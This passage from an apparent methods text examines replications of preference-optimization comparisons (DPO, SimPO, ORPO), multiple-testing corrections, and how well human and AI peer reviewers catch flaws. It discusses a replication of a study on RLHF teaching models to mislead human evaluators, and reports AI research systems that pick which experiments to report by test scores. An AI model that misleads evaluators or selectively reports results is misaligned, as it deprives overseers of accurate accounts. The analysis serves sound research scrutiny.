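A method can score highest with its best settings and still be a poor choice for someone who can do only a few training runs. For this reason, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared results across whole grids of settings in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. They trained Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, and scored the answers with a separate reward model. The grids took roughly 86,000 GPU-hours.

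At their best settings, the three methods were close. SimPO's best model beat DPO's best on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. But the search covered 24 combinations of SimPO's own settings and only five values of DPO's $\beta$. This gave SimPO more chances at a lucky run, so its small lead is weak evidence that it is better.

The gap was larger away from the best settings. When Ahrabian and colleagues compared the models at the 75th percentile of each grid, DPO won only 44.3% of comparisons with SimPO. They report that many DPO runs failed to improve on the starting model. Comparing percentiles doesn't favor a method for having more runs, but the result does depend on the range of values the researchers include in the grid. DPO would have looked more robust if they had left out its worst values of $\beta$.

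### Li's test of 20 DPO variants

Li ran the broadest test of DPO variants with repeated seeds, which is also the source of the 2.27-point standard deviation for DPO. The main experiment used Qwen 2.5 Instruct with 1.5 billion parameters. Li had the model answer the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and made preference pairs from its answers. Li then trained the model with DPO and 19 other methods, using five seeds for each, and tested every trained model on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Together, the 100 runs took only about 30 GPU-hours.

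| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Lead over DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.60 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.80 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.75 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.11 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.27 | | |
| BetaDPO | 45.8 | 4.31 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.12 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

(This DPOP is an older method that shares its name with Sun's.) The last column is the probability of a gap at least this large if the method and DPO were equally good. The probabilities for ORPO and DPOP are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, Li concludes that none of the variants significantly beat DPO.

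#### Correcting for 19 comparisons

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real difference. With 19 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 0.62$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here $0.05/19 \approx 0.0026$. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and 19 times 0.0026 is about 0.05. The tests don't have to be independent, which matters here because all 19 comparisons use the same five DPO runs. If those runs did poorly by chance, every variant would look better than it is.

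One can also multiply each p-value by 19 and keep the old threshold. ORPO's 0.013 then becomes about 0.25, and only SimPO's difference remains significant. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, gives the same result, so Li's conclusion doesn't depend on choosing a strict correction.

#### What five seeds could detect

The correction makes it harder to detect real gains. If a variant's scores vary as much as DPO's, the lead it needs with five seeds each is

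$$t \times s \times \sqrt{2/5} \;\approx\; 4.3 \times 2.27 \times 0.63 \;\approx\; 6.2 \text{ points}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation and $t$ is the number of standard errors needed for a p-value of 0.0026 with ten runs in all. A variant that was truly 6.2 points better would pass only about half the time, and one would have to be nearly eight points better to pass four times out of five. ORPO's scores varied much less, but DPO's did not, so ORPO also needed a lead of about six points.

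With five seeds and a spread of two points, a true gain of one point would pass the corrected test only about 1% of the time, so Li's stated 80% chance of detecting gains of one point or more can't be right. When the interval allows for all 19 comparisons, the data are compatible with ORPO being anywhere from two points worse than DPO to ten points better.

The published averages are good evidence that the variants are not all equal. Even without the two worst, SimPO and AlphaPO, the averages of the other 18 methods have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, compared with the roughly 1.1 expected by chance if the methods were equally good. An analysis of variance rejects equality among these 18 with a p-value far below 0.001. Li puts the effect of the loss function at about one point, which looks too low for this experiment. But these runs can't separate the effect of the losses from that of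 shared settings that suited some methods better than others.

The obvious follow-up is to train only ORPO and DPO again, using the roughly 20 new seeds per method needed to detect a two-point gain. A single comparison chosen in advance needs no correction for multiple testing. At roughly 20 minutes a run, this would take about 13 GPU-hours.

#### Seeds that changed nothing

After many of the runs had finished, Li discovered that changing the seed had no effect. In these experiments, a seed mainly affects the order of the training examples. PyTorch's DistributedSampler sets that order, and it uses seed 0 unless the program passes it another number, which Li's program never did. Each model started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples in the same order, so DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

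Someone who saw only the summary might have taken a standard deviation of zero for remarkable stability. Li instead found the cause, published it and trained five methods again with three working seeds each. DPO then scored 49.6, 49.4 and 48.2, all below its original score. SimPO's average fell from 43.4 to 38.7. The order of the five methods stayed the same, and IPO led DPO by 3.2 points, similar to its 2.6-point lead in the larger experiment. (The paper gives DPO's new standard deviation as 0.61, but that comes from dividing by the number of runs. The usual formula divides by one less and gives 0.75.)

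The same bug leaves an apparent inconsistency in the main experiment. Li reports in an appendix that 12 of the 20 methods ended training with identical losses on all five seeds, and attributes this to the sampler. But every method in the results table has a standard deviation of at least 0.60. The models always chose the most likely next token, so identical ones should have scored nearly the same. The appendix may describe older runs and the table newer ones. The p-values are provisional until someone checks this against the raw outputs, which Li released.

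Even if all the seeds worked, a 95% interval for DPO's standard deviation goes from about 1.4 to 6.5 points.

#### SimPO with a β of 0.1

SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points is far too large to be due to chance, but the settings might explain it. Li writes that each variant ran with its published default settings. The appendix gives SimPO a $\beta$ of 0.1, a common default for DPO, and a margin $\gamma$ of 0.5. Searches for SimPO's $\beta$ usually cover values around 2. A table in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024) lists 2.0 and 2.5 as the options, and Ahrabian and colleagues searched from 1.0 to 2.5.

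The difference matters because of how $\beta$ and $\gamma$ work together. Let $\Delta$ be the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. SimPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta - \gamma)$, and the strength with which it pushes a pair apart is proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$$

The push weakens once $\Delta$ passes $\gamma/\beta$. With $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.2$, that happens at 0.48, when a typical token of the preferred answer is about 1.6 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. With Li's settings, it happens at 5, when the preferred token is about 148 times as probable. Almost no pair will reach that ratio, so training keeps pushing on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, with no reference model to limit how far the model moves. The optimizer also rescales its steps, so the small $\beta$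 doesn't simply make training slower.

This is a plausible reason for SimPO's poor result, but it needs testing. Five more runs with $\beta = 2.5$ would take less than two GPU-hours. Without them, Li's experiment shows only that SimPO does badly on this task with settings its inventors didn't recommend. DPO may not have had its best settings either.

#### First place at 7 billion parameters

In a separate experiment with fewer methods, Li repeated the comparison at other model sizes. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first, and supervised finetuning on correct answers, the best offline method at 1.5 billion, came last. In the abstract, Li calls this a complete inversion of the ranking, driven by scale. But the order depends on which program marks the answers. The strict marker accepts only the expected format, and the flexible one looks for a number anywhere in the answer.

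| Method, 7 billion parameters | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Supervised finetuning | 76.4 | 80.3 |

With flexible marking, SimPO ranks fourth of five, four points behind DPO. Oddly, the more lenient program gives SimPO a lower score, perhaps because it picked up a later number when the model kept writing after its answer. Li publishes both columns and attributes the inversion to format, but still recommends SimPO for models of this size.

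SimPO's two-point lead with strict marking also comes from what is effectively one run per method. The table shows "±0.0" beside both scores because of the sampler bug, and Li didn't repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs after fixing it. If the scores of such models had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, two equally good methods would differ by two points or more about a third of the time.

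The claim about scale has another gap. Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, but mostly used full training for the smaller ones. To separate the effect of scale from that of training method, Li ran both methods at 3 billion parameters but only LoRA at 7 billion. Li says in the abstract that this design confirmed that scale caused the inversion, but admits in the body of the paper that full training at 7 billion might give a different order.

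At 3 billion parameters, format matters even more. The starting model scored 10.7% with strict marking and 62.9% with flexible marking. Supervised finetuning raised the strict score to 18.0%, the best of any method at that size, but lowered the flexible score by almost 19 points, to 44.3%.

### SimPO in other comparisons

Other teams have compared SimPO with DPO on chat benchmarks, using settings closer to those Meng and colleagues recommended. The table shows SimPO's score minus DPO's, in points.

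| Comparison | SimPO's β | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B Base | 2.5 | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| Pan and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B Base | 2.5 | +9.9 | +9.7 |
| Pan and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 2.5 | −2.5 | −7.0 |
| Pan and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 2.5 | −0.5 | −4.4 |
| Sun, Llama 3 8B Instruct | not stated | +2.2 | −1.8 |

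SimPO was well ahead on one Base model and slightly ahead on the other, but DPO was ahead on both Instruct models that Pan and colleagues tested. They suggest that the data explain this. Each Instruct model wrote its own answers, and the preferred and rejected answers differed in length by an average of 22% to 30% of the longer one, compared with 47% in the data for the Base models. SimPO's length normalization has less to correct when the lengths are similar. But the two groups of models also differ in who did the instruction tuning and where the answers came from, so this explanation remains a guess.

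None of these teams found a deficit close to 11 points in length-controlled win rate. But they tested chat and Li tested arithmetic, and a method can do well on chat and badly on arithmetic. Their results therefore can't show that Li's is wrong, though they do make the setting of $\beta$ a more likely explanation for it. Pan and colleagues searched seven values of $\beta$ for DPO as well, and the best was 0.05 or lower on every model. A shared $\beta$ of 0.1 would have suited neither method in their experiments.

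A paper can even use SimPO's name for a different loss. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) reports that its method is more stable than SimPO as $\beta$ changes. Najafi and Fyshe tried values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5, and they print SimPO's loss without the division by answer length. If their code matches the formula, a small $\beta$ is reasonable, but the baseline isn't SimPO. If their code does divide by length, the baseline is SimPO with a $\beta$ far below the usual range. A reviewer could settle this by asking for the line of code that computes the loss.

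### A replication of the "mislead humans" result

The replications discussed so far compare the scores of training methods, but another tested a claim about what RLHF does to a model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., ICLR 2025) reports that ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate. Wen and colleagues stressed that they had not set out to produce this behaviour, and other researchers have cited the paper as a natural example of misalignment.

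A group that wanted to build on the paper first ran its code on one of its tasks, in which a model reads a story, picks one of two answers to a question and argues for it. They used the version with a general reward model, and at first the result replicated, with reward rising during training and accuracy falling a little. But the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The instruction-tuned model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered "B" in 88.5% of cases.

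The group then read the code and found two causes for concern. The program cut each story to 482 tokens, although the model could accept 4,096, so for most questions the input left out the passage the model needed. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

They changed three things. They switched to a model that could read longer texts, had it reason before answering, and gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a change from about 52% to 50% in the original. In one more experiment they kept the new model and the reasoning but brought back the missing text:

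| Model and prompt | Story | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Mostly missing | Falls slightly |
| New | Complete | Rises strongly |
| New | Mostly missing | Ends much lower than with the complete story, but doesn't fall |
| Original | Complete | Not tested |

The third row complicates their account. Their summary attributes the original pattern, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, entirely to the missing text. But when they reintroduced the omission, the pattern didn't return. The change of model or the reasoning step must have mattered too, and they didn't test those separately. They argue, fairly, that the result is fragile either way. Omitting the text clearly reduced accuracy a great deal, but their runs don't show that it caused the original pattern by itself.

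They openly acknowledged that they didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or the version with a reward model trained for the task, and that they made only small checks of the paper's programming task. In those checks, the instruction-tuned model that Wen and colleagues had released scored 35%, about the same as the paper's starting model, and the program cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Each full run needed eight A100 GPUs for about three days, and they had a small academic budget. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people.

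Wen and colleagues replied that both choices were realistic. They wrote that truncation is common in popular training libraries and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They stand by the claim that their models show unintended deception, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended deception.

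The reply has some merit, since real evaluators often judge answers without reading the source. However, the group points out that the paper mentions neither choice. The paper also calls its setup "standard, innocuous practices", and readers can't judge that description if they don't know that the model usually couldn't see the relevant text. The two sides mostly agree about what the code does but disagree about which conclusion it supports. If the paper had included a sentence on each choice, readers could have decided for themselves.

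### When to call a replication failed

"Failed replication" is a serious charge, and it could be wrongly applied to several of the results above. The term fits when a team repeats the comparison behind a claim, runs the method with its inventors' recommended settings, and gets a result incompatible with the published gain.

A replication that finds no significant gain doesn't necessarily contradict the original paper. Suppose a paper reports a gain of 6 points. If a new team finds a gain of 2 points with a 95% interval from −3 to 7, the replication is inconclusive, because its result is compatible with both no gain and the full 6 points. If the team finds a gain of 1 point with an interval from −1 to 3, a gain of 6 points is no longer plausible. The published gain is uncertain too, so the proper test is whether the two gains differ by at least about two standard errors of their difference.

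| What the new team finds | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Same comparison, recommended settings, and a gain clearly smaller than the published one | The replication failed |
| An interval that includes both zero and the published gain | Nothing yet, and more runs would help |
| No gain on another model, dataset or benchmark | The claim doesn't extend that far |
| No gain with settings that the inventors didn't recommend | The method is sensitive to its settings, or the test was unfair |
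| The same numbers at first, but not after a change to the setup | The result replicated, but the explanation may be wrong |

By this standard, Li's experiment is not a failed replication of SimPO, because the task, the model and $\beta$ all differ from the original. The "mislead humans" case belongs in the last row. None of the comparisons in this section refutes a DPO variant's own headline result. Hochlehnert and colleagues came closer to refuting a headline result when they tested the released OpenRS models on the same benchmarks and found no significant gain, but they didn't repeat the training.

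Before blaming the method, a team also has to show that its own setup works. The best way is to reproduce a published number, as the group that examined the "mislead humans" paper did. If even the starting model's score is far from the published one, the problem may be in the prompt or the scoring code. The team should also send its results to the original authors before publishing, because they may recognize a wrong setting in minutes. If the two sides still disagree, the team can publish the authors' reply alongside its own account, as that group did.

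## How often human and AI reviewers notice these problems

Few published methods ever get an independent replication, so peer review is usually the only organized check before other researchers build on a result. How well it works depends on what the reviewer has to notice. In the fictional paper, a reviewer only has to read the method section carefully to ask for the missing filter row. The reviewer needs some statistics to see that a 0.4-point drop is too small to show that the margin matters, and needs information from outside the paper to discover that the authors trained the model without the filter, saw 35.5 and left out the result.

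Researchers have measured these abilities unevenly:

| What the reviewer has to do | Closest evidence | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an experiment that is absent | Requests for ablations in ICLR reviews | How often nobody asks |
| Notice that a reported result is unsound | Errors planted in real papers | Weak baselines and missing controls |
| Discover a run that the authors withheld | Audits of AI-written papers with full logs | Papers by people, who rarely publish such logs |

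### Requests for ablations at ICLR

Abramovich and Chechik started AblationBench's reviewer task with about 89,100 reviews of 22,800 submissions to ICLR from 2023 to 2025. For 48% of the submissions, at least one review contained the letters "ablat". GPT-4o read those reviews and counted the specific new ablations each reviewer requested. A general complaint such as "lack of ablation study" counted as zero. This left 5,960 papers, or 26% of submissions, with at least one specific request. On a sample the researchers labelled by hand, 88% of GPT-4o's counts were correct.

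Most of the requests seem to have been reasonable, since the authors accepted them in 41 of the 50 sampled papers. The 95% interval for the true share is about 69% to 90%. But authors under review have a strong motive to agree, and the figure doesn't show how often the new result changed anyone's view of the method.

ICLR accepted 31% of the 5,960 papers, the same as the overall acceptance rate that Abramovich and Chechik report. A request for an ablation therefore doesn't seem to make rejection more likely. That may be because so many authors supply the missing run before the decision, or because reviewers don't give it much weight.

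### Why these papers can't give a miss rate

The miss rate for absent ablations would be

$$\text{miss rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{papers that lack an important ablation and get a request for it}}{\text{papers that lack an important ablation}}$$

AblationBench includes a paper only if a reviewer asked for an ablation, so it omits papers where every reviewer missed the gap. It does allow a rough estimate of how many submissions had a gap that reviewers caught. If 82% of the 5,960 papers had a valid request, that is about 4,900 papers, or 21% of all submissions. Nobody knows how many submissions lacked an important ablation. If a quarter did, reviewers missed about 14% of them, and if four-fifths did, reviewers missed about 73%. To find out, experts would have to read a random sample of submissions, including those whose reviewers requested no ablations.

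Even the numerator is uncertain, because GPT-4o was instructed to ignore requests for comparisons that the reviewer didn't call ablations. In the fictional paper, the most useful missing row is DPO on filtered data, but a reviewer's request for it as a baseline would not have been counted. The count can also overstate how much reviewers catch, since a paper with one valid request may have three more gaps that nobody mentioned.

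### How many of the requests a model can anticipate

The benchmark gives language models two tasks. In the author task, a model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations, which Abramovich and Chechik compare with those the authors ran. This task uses 83 papers with 230 ablations. In the reviewer task, the model reads a complete submission and proposes two missing ablations, which Abramovich and Chechik compare with the reviewers' requests. In the table, recall is the share of listed ablations that the model proposed, and precision is the share of its proposals that matched a listed ablation.

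| Model | Author task: recall | Precision | Reviewer task: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 35% | 37% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 49% | 33% | 31% | 23% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 48% | 33% | 29% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 42% | 31% | 24% | 20% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41% | 30% | 32% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 32% | 30% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33% | 23% | 32% | 25% |

The best system, GPT-5.4, identifies 45% of the original ablations, according to the abstract. That figure is the average of two recall scores, and the one that applies to peer review is lower, at 37%. GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, so current ones may do better. Giving the models tools to search the files and work in several steps didn't help.

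Abramovich and Chechik also report that models that do well on one task do poorly on the other, but their table hardly supports this. GPT-5.4 comes first on both tasks, and the correlation between the two recall columns is slightly positive, at about 0.3. The reviewer task has 300 test papers, so each of its recall figures has a standard error of up to 3 points, and chance could explain most of the differences among the other models.

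Precision on the reviewer task is hard to interpret. More than half of the papers have only one requested ablation, so a model that finds it and adds one other suggestion scores 50%, even if the other suggestion is a good one that no reviewer thought of. Three language models decide by majority vote whether a suggestion matches a request, and their agreement with human labels on this task is only moderate (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

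#### The comparison with PhD students

Abramovich and Chechik asked 15 PhD students in machine learning to do the author task. Each chose an unfamiliar paper in their own area and spent at least an hour on it without AI tools. The researchers excluded five students whose answers showed they hadn't understood the task or the paper. The other ten averaged an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.43 for the model on the same papers. (F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. The model is GPT-5.4 according to the main text and Qwen 3.5 according to the appendix.) The students' advantage was largest in precision, which was 1.82 times the model's.

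If the five excluded students had counted as zeros, the group's average would have been about 0.44, roughly the same as the model's. Excluding them is fair if the goal is to measure what a competent person can do. But a conference's reviewers also include people who misunderstand the paper, and the conference can't easily discard their reviews.

The comparison also covers only planning ablations from a method section. The students never read a full submission to find what was missing. On the reviewer task, human reviewers wrote the answer key, so the benchmark can't show whether a model is better or worse than they are.

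### Two committees for the same paper

The best-known evidence on the reliability of machine learning reviews comes from two experiments in which NeurIPS reviewed some papers twice. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first as program chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split the reviewers into two groups and had both independently assess about 10% of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021. This time the committees didn't know about the experiment, although the people who submitted the duplicated papers did.

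| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

In both years, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference grew more than fivefold between those years, but there was no sign that decisions had become more arbitrary.

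The experiments don't show that reviewers miss half of all problems, because it counts as agreement when both committees accept a paper whose filter ablation is missing. Suppose each committee notices a certain flaw with probability $d$, independently of the other, and rejects the paper if and only if it notices. The committees then disagree on a share $2d(1-d)$ of the flawed papers, which is 18% whether each committee catches nine flaws in ten or only one in ten.

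Committees can also disagree about a paper when no reviewer has missed a problem. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each review score as the sum of three parts: a quality that all reviewers see, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, the shared and personal parts had almost equal variances, 1.28 and 1.27. In a simulation with this amount of personal opinion and three reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted only 63% of the first one's choices. The observed figure was about 50%, which is within the margin of error. *The Review Lottery* (2026) also simulates two committees and reproduces the 2021 disagreement rate.

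Even perfect agreement between committees would not prove that reviewers were catching problems. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree and still be wrong.

The 2021 experiment provides some direct evidence of missed problems. NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless it had a fatal flaw. Four papers that one committee had recommended were rejected for such flaws, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. The chairs later asked the people who had overseen the 203 split cases what had happened, and received feedback on 99 of them. In 48% of the answers, the paper was simply borderline. But in some cases one committee had found a significant issue that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, close prior work or a methodological flaw. Beygelzimer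 and colleagues don't say how many of these cases there were.

Ethics flags show how duplicated reviews could be used to estimate a detection rate. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. If every flag was correct and the committees worked independently, each caught about 13% or 14% of the papers that needed a flag. Mistaken flags would make this estimate too low, and obvious problems would make it too high. It is also very imprecise because only three papers overlapped. Researchers could apply the same method to requests for ablations, because both sets of reviews are public for every duplicated paper that NeurIPS accepted.

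### Errors planted in papers

A more direct way to measure detection is to put a known flaw into a paper and see who finds it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. Allowing for chance, the true detection rate for human reviews was probably no higher than about 7%. But that rate depends on the flaw, and reviewers would surely catch an obvious contradiction in the abstract more often.

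Tests of AI reviewers have been much larger. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all newer than the training data of the models tested. A language model planted 357 errors in the text, which were either errors in citations, numbers or mathematics, or general issues such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. Each altered copy contained at most four errors, and the reviewers also read a clean copy of each paper so that the researchers could count false alarms.

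The table shows detection rates on the astrophysics papers. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one had 978 lines of instructions. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which retrieves cited papers and runs code to check calculations.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |
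| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11.1% | 57.8% | 45.2% | 35.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |

The choice of model made the biggest difference. With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 found five times as many errors as Gemini. Detailed instructions tripled Gemini's rate but barely changed GPT-5.5's. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 81.1% of the errors and Skepthical found 76.7%, a difference that chance could explain. Two small open models that other teams had trained for reviewing found under 3% of the errors in either set of papers. An AI review may therefore catch most of a paper's errors or almost none, even when the errors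 are arithmetic.

These results are encouraging for the part of an audit that checks whether the number in the abstract matches the table or whether the text describes a row correctly, because the strongest systems did well on similar checks. But the benchmark covers only objective errors that a reviewer can locate in the text. It doesn't test whether a reviewer notices a missing control or an inadequate experiment. The planted error most relevant to selective reporting is a reference to evidence that the paper doesn't contain. In the fictional paper, that would be a sentence citing an ablation that the paper never reports.

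A closer test would take papers with complete tables, delete one decisive ablation row and every mention of it, and count how many reviewers ask for it. Another version would replace a well-tuned DPO baseline with a DPO result from a bad learning rate. AblationBench's author task resembles the first version because it hides existing ablations. But it removes the whole experiments section and asks the model to propose ablations, so the model never has to notice that a plausible-looking table is incomplete.

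### Runs that the authors withheld

The closest evidence on withheld runs comes from papers written by AI systems, which leave a full record of their work. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems that carry out a research project and write it up. Among other things, they asked whether the systems choose which experiments to report based on test scores, which should not affect the choice.

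For each project, the researchers took five candidate experiments whose rankings were the same on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation result had the worst test result, and let the system choose again. Both systems tended to switch to the candidates with high test scores. The resulting paper would present a single experiment with a good result and not mention the other four.

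Luo and colleagues then used a language model as an auditor for this and three other faults: a poor choice of benchmarks, leaks of test data into training, and misuse of metrics. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the system's logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives 53.7% and 81.5% for what appears to be a later version of the audit, and describes its cases as balanced, so random guessing would score 50%.

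The two percentages combine all four faults, so neither is a detection rate for withheld runs. Luo and colleagues do report that the logs helped with selective reporting in particular. Their benchmark test helps explain why the paper alone is so uninformative. When they offered one system a list of 20 datasets in random order, it picked the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. Someone reading one of its papers would see four reasonable datasets and couldn't tell why they were chosen.

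Human researchers rarely hand over logs like these. Even AuditOwl had only the repositories that authors chose to publish. A reviewer of the fictional paper is therefore much closer to the 51% condition than to the 74% one. Outsiders sometimes find omitted data later, as they did with min-p, a method of sampling text from a model.

### Whether an AI reviewer gives the same score twice

Concerns about AI reviewers often focus on whether their scores are stable. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a study by Zongrui Yang's team at the University of Auckland. The team collected nearly 14,000 AI-generated reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with each model reviewing each paper ten times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Sol, the steadiest model, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. The title is therefore wrong, since the model's scores drifted for only the other 43.5%.

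Ten identical scores is a demanding test. If a model had the same chance $q$ of giving its usual score to every paper, it would give that score ten times in a row with probability $q^{10}$, and $q^{10} = 0.565$ gives a $q$ of about 94%. For two other models, the share of papers with ten identical scores was in the low thirties, which gives a $q$ of about 89%. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers. Voss treats a shift from 6 to 7 as failure at a reviewer's most basic task. Most human reviewers would probably fail by that standard too, though nobody has tested them on ten reviews of the same paper with no memory of earlier attempts.

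Differences between models are much larger. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. Gemini Flash's ratings averaged 8.08, and it rated 96% of the papers a weak accept or better. Claude Haiku's averaged 3.95, and it rated only 7% that highly. For comparison, ICLR accepted 27% of valid submissions in 2026. The way the question is asked can also matter. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), models estimated a paper's percentile once as part of a review and again in a fresh session without writing a review. The two estimates correlated at 0.90 for Claude Opus 5.5 but only 0.52 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

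Score stability does not measure how well a reviewer detects problems. A reviewer that gives every paper an 8 is perfectly stable but catches nothing, while one whose scores vary might find the same missing ablation every time and change only its judgment of how much that matters. To test whether a reviewer consistently notices selective reporting, researchers would have to compare the problems listed in the ten reviews, not just the scores. Authors can also exploit scoring errors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a study in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated submissions under the most successful deceptive strategy tested.

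### The ICML 2026 experiment

People and language models increasingly review papers together, and ICML 2026 provided a rare chance to study the effects with a randomized experiment. The conference's conservative rule banned reviewers from using language models. Its permissive rule let reviewers use them to understand a paper and its related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or suggest its weaknesses.

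Kim and colleagues started with 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to the permissive rule and randomly moved 10% of them to the conservative one.

| Outcome | Conservative rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews (standardized) | −0.05 | +0.03 |

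The rule had almost no effect on decisions or scores. The researchers also compared reviewers who were willing to follow either rule and were randomly assigned one. On 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% interval of ±0.07. In that comparison, reviews written under the permissive rule were slightly longer, but area chairs didn't rate them any better.

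Many reviewers broke the rules, which makes the results harder to interpret. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative rule said they had used a language model, compared with 91.5% under the permissive one. Software that detects AI text found a smaller difference, classing 48% of reviews from the randomly assigned conservative group as fully human-written, compared with 35% from the permissive group. By both measures the rule changed behaviour, so reviewers ignoring it doesn't fully explain the null result. But the experiment estimates the effect of the rule, and the effect of using a model could be larger.

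The study also provides little evidence about missing ablations. Asking a model what is wrong with the paper might reveal them, but the permissive rule prohibited this, although 36.5% of reviewers under that rule reported at least one forbidden use. None of the outcomes measured how many problems a review identified, so two groups of reviewers could give the same average score even if one asked for far more of the right experiments.

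The area chairs' ratings are a poor substitute for such a count. An extra 1,000 characters in a review was associated with a rating 0.20 higher, and adjusting for length halved the small advantage of the permissive rule. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier NeurIPS experiment in which evaluators preferred reviews that the researchers had padded with useless text. If area chairs mistake length for quality, a reviewer can get a higher rating by requesting more ablations, even if the paper doesn't need them.

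### Useful requests and false alarms

Finding more missing ablations is worthwhile only if most of the extra requests are good. On the reviewer task, GPT-5.4 would make 200 suggestions for 100 papers, and about 62 would match something a reviewer asked for. Some of the other 138 would also be good ideas. For the author task, Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's suggestions by hand. Of these, 58 were ablations the papers' authors had run, seven were others that would have been valuable additions, and 40 were neither.

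The match rate would be lower on ordinary submissions, because every paper in the benchmark has at least one concrete request, while only 26% of ICLR submissions do. If a model made two suggestions for every submission, and matched requests at the benchmark rate on the submissions that had them, only about 8% of its suggestions would match a request.

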